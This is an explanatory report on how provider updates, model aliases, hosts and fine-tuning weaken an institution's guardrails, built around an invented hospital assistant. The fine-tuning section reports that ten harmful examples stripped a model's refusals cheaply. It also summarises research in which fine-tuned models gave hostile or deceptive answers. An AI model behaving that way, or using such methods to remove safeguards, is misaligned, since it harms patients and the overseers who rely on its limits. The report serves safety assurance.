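# How changes to third-party AI models, retrieval and orchestration weaken an institution's control over guardrails

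## The parts of a deployed AI system and who controls each

Guardrails are the parts of an AI system that limit what it says or does: refusals the model learned in training, written instructions, filters on its answers, restrictions on its tools, and people who check its work. Hospitals, banks, courts and public agencies promise these guardrails to patients, customers and regulators, and are answerable for the system's outputs. But they rarely own the whole system. It is usually built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write answers. A provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google develops the model and sells access to it. A host, often a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, may run the model on its own servers, and a vendor may supply much of the software between the host and the institution's staff. Each of these companies can change its own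 part of the system, and some of those changes alter what the guardrails do.

### A hospital assistant

A hospital might use an AI assistant to answer messages that patients send through its website. The assistant explains how to prepare for a scan, when to remove a dressing and which clinic to call. The hospital promises that the assistant will never give dosing advice without a clinician's review. Dosing advice means any statement about how much of a medicine to take, or when. A nurse, pharmacist or doctor must approve any answer that contains dosing advice before it goes to the patient. Other answers go straight to the patient.

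This hospital is invented, but real systems look much like it. Vanderbilt Health's patient portal has an assistant that combines an OpenAI model, running on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with the health system's own triage protocols. It helps patients write clearer messages to their care teams, and Vanderbilt promises that it offers no medical advice. At BJC HealthCare and the WashU School of Medicine, software from the record vendor Epic drafts replies to patients, and WashU promises that a member of the care team reviews, edits or discards every draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that live pilots of AI-drafted replies ran mainly inside Epic's message inbox, often with OpenAI's GPT-4 and local customisation. Limits on dosing also have a precedent. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026)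 reports that clinicians who evaluated a tool for writing discharge summaries concluded that it should keep the practitioner's wording about medicines and calculate no doses.

### The path of one request

A patient has missed an evening tablet of a blood thinner and writes to ask whether to take two the next day.

The message first reaches the patient portal, an application that the record vendor writes and updates. The hospital chooses which features to turn on. The portal passes the message, with a list of the patient's medicines, to the orchestration layer, the software that assembles the model's input, calls tools and applies checks. Some hospitals write this layer themselves, while others buy it as part of the vendor's product, in which case the vendor can change it in an ordinary software release.

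The orchestration layer searches a store of documents, the retrieval corpus, and adds relevant passages to the model's input, a process called retrieval-augmented generation. For the blood-thinner question, the search might return the hospital's policy on missed doses and a page from a licensed drug reference. The hospital can revise its policy, but only the publisher can revise the reference. Vanderbilt's assistant similarly draws on both local protocols and nationally recognised nursing guidelines.

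The next part is the prompt, the full text the model receives. It contains standing instructions (the system prompt), the medicines list, the retrieved passages and the patient's question. The hospital's pharmacists wrote one of the instructions, which is to mark an answer for review if it involves a dose. A gateway then sends the prompt out of the hospital's network. The gateway is software that holds the access keys, logs the traffic and can choose which model answers. A hospital can run its own gateway or rent one.

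The host filters the prompt. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes how Amazon's filtering service does this. The service checks the input against all the policies the customer has configured, in parallel to save time. If a policy blocks the input, the service sends the application a preset message and discards the model's work. Otherwise, the service also checks the model's answer, and can replace it with a preset message or mask sensitive information in it.

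The model sits between these two checks. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the provider decides what they are. The provider may also add instructions and filters, or choose which model handles the request.

The answer returns through the gateway to the orchestration layer, where the hospital runs a final check for dosing advice. This check could use a list of drug names and units, or a safety classifier, which is a separate, smaller model that checks text and can block or divert it. Answers that pass go to the patient, and flagged answers go into a queue for a clinician. If the model's output is a tool request, such as a lookup of the patient's last kidney test, the orchestration layer runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the updated prompt through the same steps again.

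### Kinds of guardrail

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts guardrails by layer. It assigns the model layer to the provider when the institution rents access, and to the institution when it runs an open-weight model, one that anyone can download. This division is a little too simple because it puts the system prompt in the model layer, and the hospital writes at least part of that prompt even when it rents the model. The provider does control the model's trained refusals, but these reflect its general policies and were not trained on the hospital's promise.

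The host's filters may not cover the hospital's promise about dosing advice either. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as the main categories for models on Azure, and further checks for things such as attacks on the model, protected text and personal information. Dosing advice is not among them, so a hospital could switch on every filter and get no help with its promise. Amazon's service lets customers configure denied topics, and a hospital could make dosing one of them. The hospital would then control the topic, but Amazon would control the model that recognises it. Amazon periodically updates the models behind its filters without any action by the customer, and recommends that customers keep testing.

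All these filters work on content. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) distinguishes these guardrails, which operate between the model and the user, from controls on actions, which operate between the model's proposals and the institution's own systems. It treats the two as complementary. In the hospital, the action that matters is sending a reply. If the messaging software blocks any reply that lacks a clinician's approval, the review no longer depends on how the model words its answer.

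How well such a rule works depends on how much judgement it needs. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes that software should enforce a rule at the moment of action when the relevant facts are available beforehand and the rule is clear-cut. A rule that a purchasing agent must get a person's approval above 5,000 euros meets these conditions, but a requirement that it rank suppliers fairly does not. WashU's rule is easy to enforce because a person handles every draft, though this requires attention in a system where clinicians receive more than 5 million messages a year. The invented hospital's rule is harder to enforce because a program must first decide whether "carry on with your evening tablet as before" counts as dosing advice. Each time the program misses such advice, an unreviewed answer goes to a patient.

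### Trust boundaries

Security engineers call the places where one party's control ends "trust boundaries". In threat modelling, they examine a system's design to find what could go wrong, usually with a diagram of how data flows between its parts, where dotted lines mark the trust boundaries. *Threat Modeling*, an article on Microsoft's method by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, defines such a line by the fact that "you don't trust what's on the other side".

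The term "trust boundary" is fairly new. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* finds no mention of it in the 2002 edition of the textbook *Writing Secure Code* and a full definition in the 2003 edition. The post connects it with an older idea, the trusted computing base, meaning the functions on which everything else in a system depends. There, "trusted" means that people rely on these functions because they have no alternative. That sense fits the hospital's position better than the usual one. For an institution, a trust boundary is a point where data or control passes to a party whose behaviour the institution has to trust because it cannot inspect it. The hospital has one such boundary at the vendor's software and another at the host's interface. There may be a third between the host and the provider, which the hospital cannot see.

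The usual advice is to validate whatever the other companies' systems return. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists service interfaces among its examples of boundaries and notes that data crossing a boundary may need to be validated or blocked. This works well for data with a fixed form, such as a date. But checking whether a friendly paragraph about tablets amounts to dosing advice requires interpreting its meaning, and the hospital's check will sometimes get it wrong. Validation therefore reduces the hospital's dependence on the other companies but doesn't remove it.

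Hernan and colleagues note that threats often appear only when someone combines systems, because the combination breaks an assumption behind one of them. Guardrails can fail in the same way. On Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI agents (models that use tools), a guardrail that a customer assigns to an agent fully overrides the one on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the model and the agent have violence filters set to different levels, and only the agent's level applies. The agent's tool calls go unscanned because its guardrail includes no checks on them. An administrator who looked only at the model's settings would be wrong about which protections apply to the agent.

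### The configuration

It helps to write down everything that can affect an answer. Let the configuration at time t be

C(t) = (weights, prompts, corpus, filters, routing, tools, settings).

Routing is the choice of which model handles the request. Settings include length limits and the degree of randomness in the model's choice of words. An output depends on the patient's message, C(t) and that randomness. Control over the hospital assistant's seven components divides roughly as follows.

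| Component | What the hospital controls | What others control | What the hospital can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The choice of model | Provider: training and updates. Host: how it runs the model | The model name that the interface returns |
| Prompts | Its own instructions, including the one on dosing | Vendor: templates. Provider: any hidden instructions | Its own text, and the templates if the vendor shows them |
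| Corpus | Its policies and leaflets | Publisher: the drug reference | The documents in its store |
| Filters | Its dosing check, and some host settings | Host and provider: the classifiers | Its own check, and the results that the host reports |
| Routing | The gateway's rules, if it runs the gateway | Vendor, host and provider: later choices | The gateway's log |
| Tools | Permissions, including permission to send | Vendor: the tools' code | Permissions, and calls that pass through its software |
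| Settings | The values it sends | Host and provider: defaults and limits | The values it sends |

Two or more parties share control of almost every part in the table. A party can also control a setting without seeing how it is applied. For example, the hospital can choose a filter's threshold but can't see the classifier that applies it. The hospital's choice of threshold is also sometimes limited, since only customers Microsoft has approved can turn off the filters on models that Azure sells directly.

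Suppose the hospital tests its assistant in March with 500 sample messages and finds no unreviewed dosing advice. The result is evidence about the March configuration, C(March), but a patient who writes in June gets an answer from C(June). C(t) consists of V(t), the parts the hospital can inspect, and H(t), the parts it cannot, and the hospital's promise covers both. In June, staff can confirm that V(t) is the same as it was in March. The test result still applies only if H(t) has also stayed the same in every respect that affects dosing advice, and staff cannot establish that by inspecting V(t).

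H(t) is large in practice. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine providers and seven hosts using only what an outsider can observe. They could not inspect production system prompts or classifiers, and no provider in their sample disclosed in its responses how it had routed a request. The model name in a response is only the provider's assertion. They also noted that Azure filters content by default and OpenAI's own interface does not, so the same model can behave differently depending on which service hosts it. A change to any of these hidden parts can be a silent update, meaning that no public notice ties it to a named version and date. In *Your Model Is a Dependency*, Soto Valero (2026) draws a comparison with ordinary software, which has direct dependencies that its developers choose and can fix at a given version, and transitive dependencies that arrive with them.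 The hospital can fix its prompt and its corpus, but it cannot control most of what comes with the model because, as Soto Valero notes, pinning a model's name does not pin the computation behind it.

### Three claims about a guardrail

When the hospital tells a regulator that a guardrail stops unreviewed dosing advice, it could mean any of these:

1. The guardrail existed in the service at the time.
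2. The guardrail ran on this request.
3. This output kept the promise.

A guardrail must exist in order to run, but its existence doesn't show that it ran, and neither fact shows that the system's answer kept the promise. An answer about parking keeps the promise even with every filter switched off, while an answer that passed through every filter can still break it. Koch similarly defines assurance evidence, which should show what controls exist, whether they executed and what effect they had.

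An Azure deployment can have a filter that doesn't run on every request. If the filtering system is down or too slow, the request still completes, without filtering. The response carries the same success code as a filtered one, and the only sign is an error message inside the filter results, which Microsoft advises developers to check for. A hospital whose software ignores that message could truthfully say that its service had a filter, but it would not know which answers had gone unfiltered. Attestation, a signed statement of which program ran, addresses whether the filter ran. It doesn't establish whether the filter works, because a filter can run exactly as designed and still fail to recognise dosing advice.

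Human review has the same weakness. Biro and colleagues gave primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patient messages, some of which contained errors, and the physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to a summary by epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that they missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. Those replies were reviewed by a clinician only if review means that someone pressed the button. A patient who reads the hospital's promise of clinician review presumably takes it to mean that someone checked the dose. The hospital would do well to decide which kind of review it is promising before it collects evidence that the review takes place.

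Checking the third claim requires the outputs, which the vendor's design can hide from clinicians. In April 2026, TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* described a version of Epic's patient chatbot that did not let the care team see transcripts. Epic's reason, patient privacy, is fair, but without the transcripts the clinicians responsible for a patient cannot tell whether an answer contained a dose. By contrast, the record-search platform in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* logs each use of a reusable task with the response and its citations, so staff can evaluate the task again after a model change and find the users affected by a defect.

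## What a model name does and does not identify

The hospital can repeat its tests after a model change only if its staff learn of the change. Usually their only evidence is the model's name, which appears in the contract, the software's settings, the gateway's log and the provider's safety report. These sources often use different names for the same model, and a name can refer to a different model in June than it did in March.

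### Products, aliases and snapshots

GPT-5 is a product name that OpenAI used for a family of models of different sizes, each with its own identifier for use in software. A snapshot is one fixed version of one model, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias, such as gpt-5, is a name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. Software that requests an alias gets whichever snapshot the alias points to at the time. When the provider points the alias to a new snapshot, the software keeps working without an error.

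OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records many such moves. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI pointed gpt-realtime-mini, a voice model alias, to a December 2025 snapshot and told customers who needed the October snapshot to request it by its dated name. Another alias, chat-latest, follows the model ChatGPT uses, and OpenAI recommends other models for production use. OpenAI released chat-latest on 5 May 2026 and had updated it five times by 24 November. The update entries give a date but no identifier for the new snapshot.

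One of the updates fell on 28 May, the same day that, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and for developers so that it wrote more naturally and gave fewer long or heavily bulleted answers. Even a style change could matter to the hospital, because its dosing check works on the wording of an answer. A program that looks for drug names and units will probably catch "5 mg at 8 pm" in a list more often than "just take the next one as usual" in a friendly sentence.

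Customers can't always find out which model an alias points to. In *More detailed information about models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complained that OpenAI's automated list of models does not show this, and posted a table that had taken hours to compile by hand.

A model name's format also doesn't show whether it is an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers between the two releases, and it calls the belief that the newer names can be redirected to other snapshots "a common misconception". Abraham and Bucknall's *Silent Updates* describes the newer names correctly in one passage but lists claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias in another.

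OpenAI has also moved away from dated model names. In early October 2026, its list of model names included gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 but no dated name for any GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that snapshots let customers lock in a version, then gives gpt-6-astra as the only identifier. A customer cannot tell from this whether gpt-6-astra is a fixed snapshot or an alias that has pointed to only one snapshot so far. Google Cloud's table of aliases had a similar problem in May 2026. It pointed gemini-2.0-flash to gemini-2.0-flash-001, but gemini-2.5-pro to itself. If Google released a second stable version of gemini-2.5-pro, a log entry with that name would not show which version had answered.

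### What "pinned" promises

Pinning a model means requesting a snapshot by its own name instead of by an alias, which the provider can move to a different snapshot. The three large American providers make different promises to customers who pin models.

Google makes the loosest promise, that its stable models "usually don't change", and recommends them for most production software. Names that end in "latest" switch to each new release, which may be a stable, preview or experimental model, and Google gives two weeks' notice by email. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces Google's release notes, shows that gemini-flash-latest switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, the day Google released that model. Two weeks is not long for a hospital whose pharmacists have to read 500 test answers, and the email may go to the vendor that holds the account.

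Anthropic makes a more exact promise, that it will not update the weights or configuration of an existing identifier and will give any new version a new one. But the promise excludes the serving infrastructure, which includes the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the software that picks each next word from the model's scores). Anthropic warns that updates to this infrastructure occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour and are the most likely explanation when a stable model behaves unexpectedly. "Configuration" here is therefore much narrower than C(t), the full list of components that affect an answer. Anthropic's wording was less careful in October 2025, when its *Choosing a model* stated that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform and did not change.

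OpenAI's promise sounds the broadest because it concerns behaviour. OpenAI says that with a snapshot, "performance and behavior remain consistent". But the company's changelog lists three changes that left the models' names the same. On 3 February 2026 OpenAI announced that new serving software made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster, with the weights unchanged. In March it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 received images and told customers they didn't need to do anything. In September it fixed another image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after their release, and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. A hospital whose patients send photographs of their tablet boxes would have had to test again in September, even though it had changed nothing itself.

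The software that runs a model can also affect its text. A language model scores every possible next word, and computers calculate these scores with a limited number of digits. If new software adds the same numbers in a different order, the rounding differs slightly. This usually makes no difference, but when two words have almost equal scores, it can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. Some services let customers turn off the deliberate randomness in word choice by setting a value called temperature to zero, or make it repeatable with a number called a seed. Abraham and Bucknall point out that these controls reduce variation within a snapshot but don't guarantee that the same snapshot is still running. Customers of GPT-6 Astra cannot set a custom temperature.

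Pinning also ends when the provider retires the snapshot. OpenAI promises in *Deprecations* to notify affected customers by email and in its documentation. It plans to shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release. In *Clarification needed*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer whose dated version of GPT-5 mini was about to be retired asked whether switching to the alias gpt-5-mini would be safe. Switching would not have avoided the shutdown, because the alias has the same shutdown date.

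Companies handle requests for a model differently after its retirement date. On Google Cloud, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, so the assistant stops and somebody investigates. Groq, a host, has automatically sent requests for some old versions of Meta's Llama models to newer ones, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Redirection is more convenient but worse for the hospital's guardrail, because patients would keep receiving answers, now from a model that no one at the hospital had tested.

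### One name over nineteen months

The Chinese provider DeepSeek offered a model under the name deepseek-chat from May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall found from DeepSeek's release notes that the model behind the name changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek kept the name so that customers' existing software would go on working. Because it did, a customer who didn't read the release notes had no reason to notice the changes.

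DeepSeek's documented releases were not silent updates, because its release notes gave their versions and dates. OpenAI's September image fix wasn't silent either. An unannounced change to a safety classifier is a silent update, even if the weights stay the same. OpenAI's updates to chat-latest fall in between, since they have a date but no named snapshot. This distinction helps in judging providers, but it matters less to the hospital, whose March tests are out of date whether or not anyone published a notice.

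DeepSeek later replaced deepseek-chat with more specific names. In April 2026, it pointed the old name to a model called deepseek-v4-flash and announced that the old name would stop working on 24 July (DeepSeek, 2026). A week after that deadline, DeepSeek upgraded the model behind the new name as well, though customers who had switched to it might have expected a fixed model. The architecture and size stayed the same, but DeepSeek had repeated the post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model how to answer and what to refuse. It upgraded the model only in the developer interface, not in its own app.

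Tencent Cloud, another host, then told customers that its deepseek-v4-flash would remain the earlier preview version and that it was postponing the automatic upgrade. For a time, the same identifier referred to different models at DeepSeek and Tencent. Tencent's decision helped customers who wanted stability, but a hospital that compared test results from the two services would have been comparing different models. By November 2026, DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) was announcing features for a model called deepseek-flash, a name with no date or version number.

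### What outsiders can check

These cases could be unusual, so a survey is useful. Abraham and Bucknall built a scorecard of 29 questions about what companies disclose after they release a model, such as whether customers can pin a version and whether safety results refer to the version on sale. They applied it to nine providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They applied four further questions to seven hosts, including Amazon's Bedrock, Azure and Google's Vertex AI.

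They fixed the questions and scoring rules in advance. One person then scored every company using public documents, archived copies and ordinary access to the services, and supported each score with a source, a date and a passage of text. A co-author checked whether the evidence justified the scores and whether similar evidence had received similar scores. This is weaker than having two people score everything separately, and the paper reports no measure of agreement between raters.

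The providers averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37. Meta scored lowest with 8 and OpenAI highest with 23. A low score means outsiders could find little evidence, which does not prove bad practice inside the company. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the total, which combines measures as different as how much notice a provider gives before it retires a model and whether its changelog is machine-readable.

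| What an outsider could find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented way to pin a snapshot | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to link a response to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 |

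The last two rows are probably the most reliable, although they are also the most striking. A single counterexample would overturn either zero, and Abraham and Bucknall searched for one in documentation, archives, software libraries and the appendices of safety reports. The first row may be out of date, because they consulted OpenAI's documents in May 2026, before GPT-5.6 was released without dated names.

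The paper uses these questions to look for a chain of custody, meaning an unbroken, checkable link from the evaluated system to the system that produced a given output. The chain needs to connect the name the service returns, the snapshot in the safety report and the content policy that applied to that snapshot. None of the nine providers had a complete chain.

A model name in a log may not be enough to find that model's safety test results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, gives scores for different kinds of harmful request. The card lists results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, which are parts of the product family, but does not match these names to dated snapshots. Suppose the hospital's log records that gpt-5-2025-08-07 wrote an answer, and a regulator asks how that model performed in OpenAI's safety tests. The hospital could guess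 that the tests used something close to that snapshot, since OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, but it could not show this. OpenAI's usage policies would not help because they apply to the whole service and not to a version. Once OpenAI shuts down the snapshot, the hospital will also be unable to run the tests itself.

Anthropic came closest to closing this gap. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, which customers can request by name. However, some results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst a model could do, but those scores don't describe the model the hospital rents. Even if the report matched every result to its snapshot, a customer would still have to trust Anthropic that the named snapshot,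 with the same instructions and filters, produced a particular answer.

A pharmacist who informally tests dosing questions in ChatGPT may learn little about the hospital's assistant, which could be running a different version with different instructions and filters. Seven of the providers ran both a public chatbot and a developer interface, and none of them disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot used.

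### One model at several hosts

A model's name can also change with the host. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 becomes anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0 on Amazon's Bedrock, while Google Cloud puts an @ sign before the date. These names are easy to translate, but the services behind them can differ in ways that the names don't show.

One example is Azure's default content filter, which OpenAI's own interface lacks. Suppose the hospital's developers test a GPT-5 model through OpenAI and then deploy it on Azure. In the tests, the model responds to a patient's message about an episode of self-harm by directing them to a crisis line. On Azure, a self-harm filter might block that message before the patient gets any answer. The test results would then be wrong for the service patients use, even though they were accurate for OpenAI's.

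Hosts can also run the same weights at different numerical precision. Storing each weight with fewer bits, known as quantisation, saves memory and money but can change the model's answers. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Together AI says it serves in a four-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq does not disclose its precision. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts that published the precision of its models. The other six may well serve models at full quality, but customers cannot tell. They could presumably publish the same short detail for each model, as Together AI does.

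Retirement dates differ as well. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. The gap for Cohere's command-r-03-2024 was 338 days. Longer availability gives a hospital more time to test a replacement. But during those months a Bedrock customer could no longer compare Bedrock's answers with those from Anthropic's service to the same questions, which had been the best way to tell whether an odd answer came from the model or from the host.

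### What a hash proves

Replicate, another of the seven hosts, identifies each deployment by a content hash instead of a chosen name. A content hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file will in practice change the string. Old versions remain available under their own hashes. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other company in their sample. They conclude that someone who records the hash during an evaluation can later verify that Replicate is serving exactly the same files.

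That conclusion depends on trusting Replicate. Anyone who has the files that the hospital evaluated can hash them and check that the result matches the string the host displays. The hospital might be able to do this itself with an open-weight model, but it can't with a closed model because it never receives the files. Even a match shows only that the string is the correct hash for those files, not that the server that answered a patient's message had loaded them. A host could load different files, by mistake or on purpose, and continue to display the same string.

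A hash also covers only the files that went into it. If the host puts a filter in front of the model, the filter can change while s stays the same. If the hashed package downloads its weights from somewhere else when it starts, the hash may not even identify the weights.

Still, the hospital should record hashes where a host offers them. A provider's staff decide whether an update is big enough to deserve a new model name or a line in the changelog, but any change to the files produces a new hash. A hash also makes the host's claim about what it served specific enough for evidence to disprove, because it identifies one set of files, while a name like "GPT-5" could refer to many. To establish that the claim is true, the hospital would need evidence from the machine that ran the model, in a form that the host could not have altered.

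## Changes to the weights: fine-tuning, compression and open models

Companies other than the original provider often change a model's weights. A hospital's vendor, for example, might train a model further on medical conversations or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Either step can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals, and the result may keep the original model's name. A hash can show that the model's files have changed, but not whether the model still refuses what the original refused.

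### How refusals get into the weights

Providers teach refusals in post-training, after a model has learned to predict text. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns from people's judgements about which answers are better. Both methods adjust the same weights that the model uses for everything else, so refusal is a learned tendency, not a separate rule that someone could read or lock.

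Fine-tuning adjusts the weights again, usually with a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe it as a search for the weights θ that maximise

Σ log p(answer | prompt; θ),

where the sum runs over the training examples and p is the probability that the model gives the desired answer. Only the training examples count towards this sum. If they are all patients' questions with helpful replies, the training favours any change that makes such replies more likely, including a general readiness to answer. Nothing in the sum penalises the loss of a refusal on some other subject.

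Refusal also seems to be concentrated in the first few words of a reply and to depend on a single direction in the model's internal activity, according to earlier findings cited in Kaya (2026), *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* A model that starts its reply with "Sure" is more likely to go on helping, so a small change in the odds of the first word can change the whole answer.

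How much fine-tuning weakens a model's guardrails also depends on the kind of training example. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary harmless data did fairly modest damage. Training a model to answer harmless questions it had been refusing did much more, and the model could not learn this as a narrow exception. This is a problem for a hospital whose assistant refuses to tell worried parents what to do about a swallowed tablet, because staff would naturally want to collect such questions and train the assistant to answer them.

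### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 7B Chat. They assembled 330 requests that the two companies' policies prohibit and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. They then fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of answers scored 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Mixing 500 examples of refusals into the data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 19.7%, still more than three times its original rate. When the aim was to remove the guardrails, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised the share from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20.

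Those models are old, but newer ones show similar losses. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, fine-tuned four open-weight models on up to five kinds of harmless data and averaged each model's refusal rate over seven tests. The rate fell in 15 of 16 cases. These are the results for the two models that they trained on all five kinds:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, refusals | Llama 3.2 3B, refusals |
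|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80.3% | 78.1% |
| Mathematics | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| Medicine | 56.5% | 62.4% |
| Law | 51.9% | 42.2% |
| Computer code | 51.1% | 13.6% |
| General instructions | 40.4% | 33.9% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The averages also combine test results that differ widely. The medical version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in one test and 22.1% in another.

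Seth and colleagues also built a clinical assistant by training Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Its score on medical exam questions held steady, so a vendor that tested only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

General safety tests can miss failures in the specific task a model is used for, as happened with their loan assistant. After training on 1,035 credit decisions, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts about fair lending, however, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The original model already handled these prompts very poorly, despite its high general refusal rate. The hospital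 has the same problem because no general safety test covers its dosing rule.

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reports much smaller losses. Paramkusham trained three small models on medical, legal and financial data, with 9,502 to 15,000 examples for each field. In the models that had safety training, the share of harmful requests answered rose by 3.3 percentage points on average and 10.3 at most. An earlier scoring method had shown a collapse in Llama 3.2 1B's refusals, but it had miscounted many refusals as harmful answers. It looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and the model wrote curly ones.

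*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with the general models they came from. Each model received 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Seven medical models did better than their originals, and the average violation rate fell by 3.4 points, a difference that could easily be chance. However, many of the originals were Llama models, and every Llama model in the study carried out more than 60% of the harmful instructions, so fine-tuning had less room to make them worse than it had with the models Seth and colleagues started with.

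Differences in training data may explain some of the disagreement. Paramkusham's medical examples were multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which probably teach a model less about when to help than thousands of conversations do. The small losses from training on mathematics fit this explanation, but none of these studies tested it. Seth and colleagues also have an interest in showing that the problem is serious, because they work for the company that makes the repair software their paper presents.

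A hospital that tests a model only in English could miss a loss of safety in another language. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports that training a multilingual model on 400 news summaries improved its summaries but raised its rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 4.5 points. In another experiment, fine-tuning raised the Korean rate by 14.1 points, while random weight changes of the same size had no detectable effect. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to the damage it does.

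Fine-tuning may also weaken behaviours other than refusals. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with a medically fine-tuned version. Both were tested on 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details. The medical version made biased judgements in 13 pairs and the original in 6. With so few cases, the difference could be chance, but the medical version also did worse on every other safety measure in the study.

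### Training on wrong answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the team called emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

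Training a model on wrong advice has a similar effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on sets of incorrect answers about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, and subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. A hospital's staff are also more likely to miss subtle errors when they check training data.

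Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion weights. It usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. The training sets in all these experiments consisted of bad answers. A hospital's archive might contain a few outdated doses among thousands of sound replies, and the experiments don't show how those few would affect a model.

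### Who does the fine-tuning

The hospital can best see what fine-tuning changed when it does the work itself. It knows which data it used and when, and it can put the same questions to the model before and after. If the vendor does the fine-tuning, the hospital may see only a release note about better medical answers. It may have no original model to compare against, and no way to tell whether a change in tone came from new weights or a new prompt.

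Customers of a provider's fine-tuning service upload examples, and the provider trains the model and keeps the weights. Microsoft screens the uploaded data for harmful content and tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI also promises, in *Safety checks*, to test all fine-tuned models. A hospital training a model alone would have to arrange such tests itself. But the provider chooses which categories of harm its tests cover, and it can change the tests. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer retrained GPT-4.1 mini with data and settings that had previously passed, but the new model failed the safety evaluation. According to a reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

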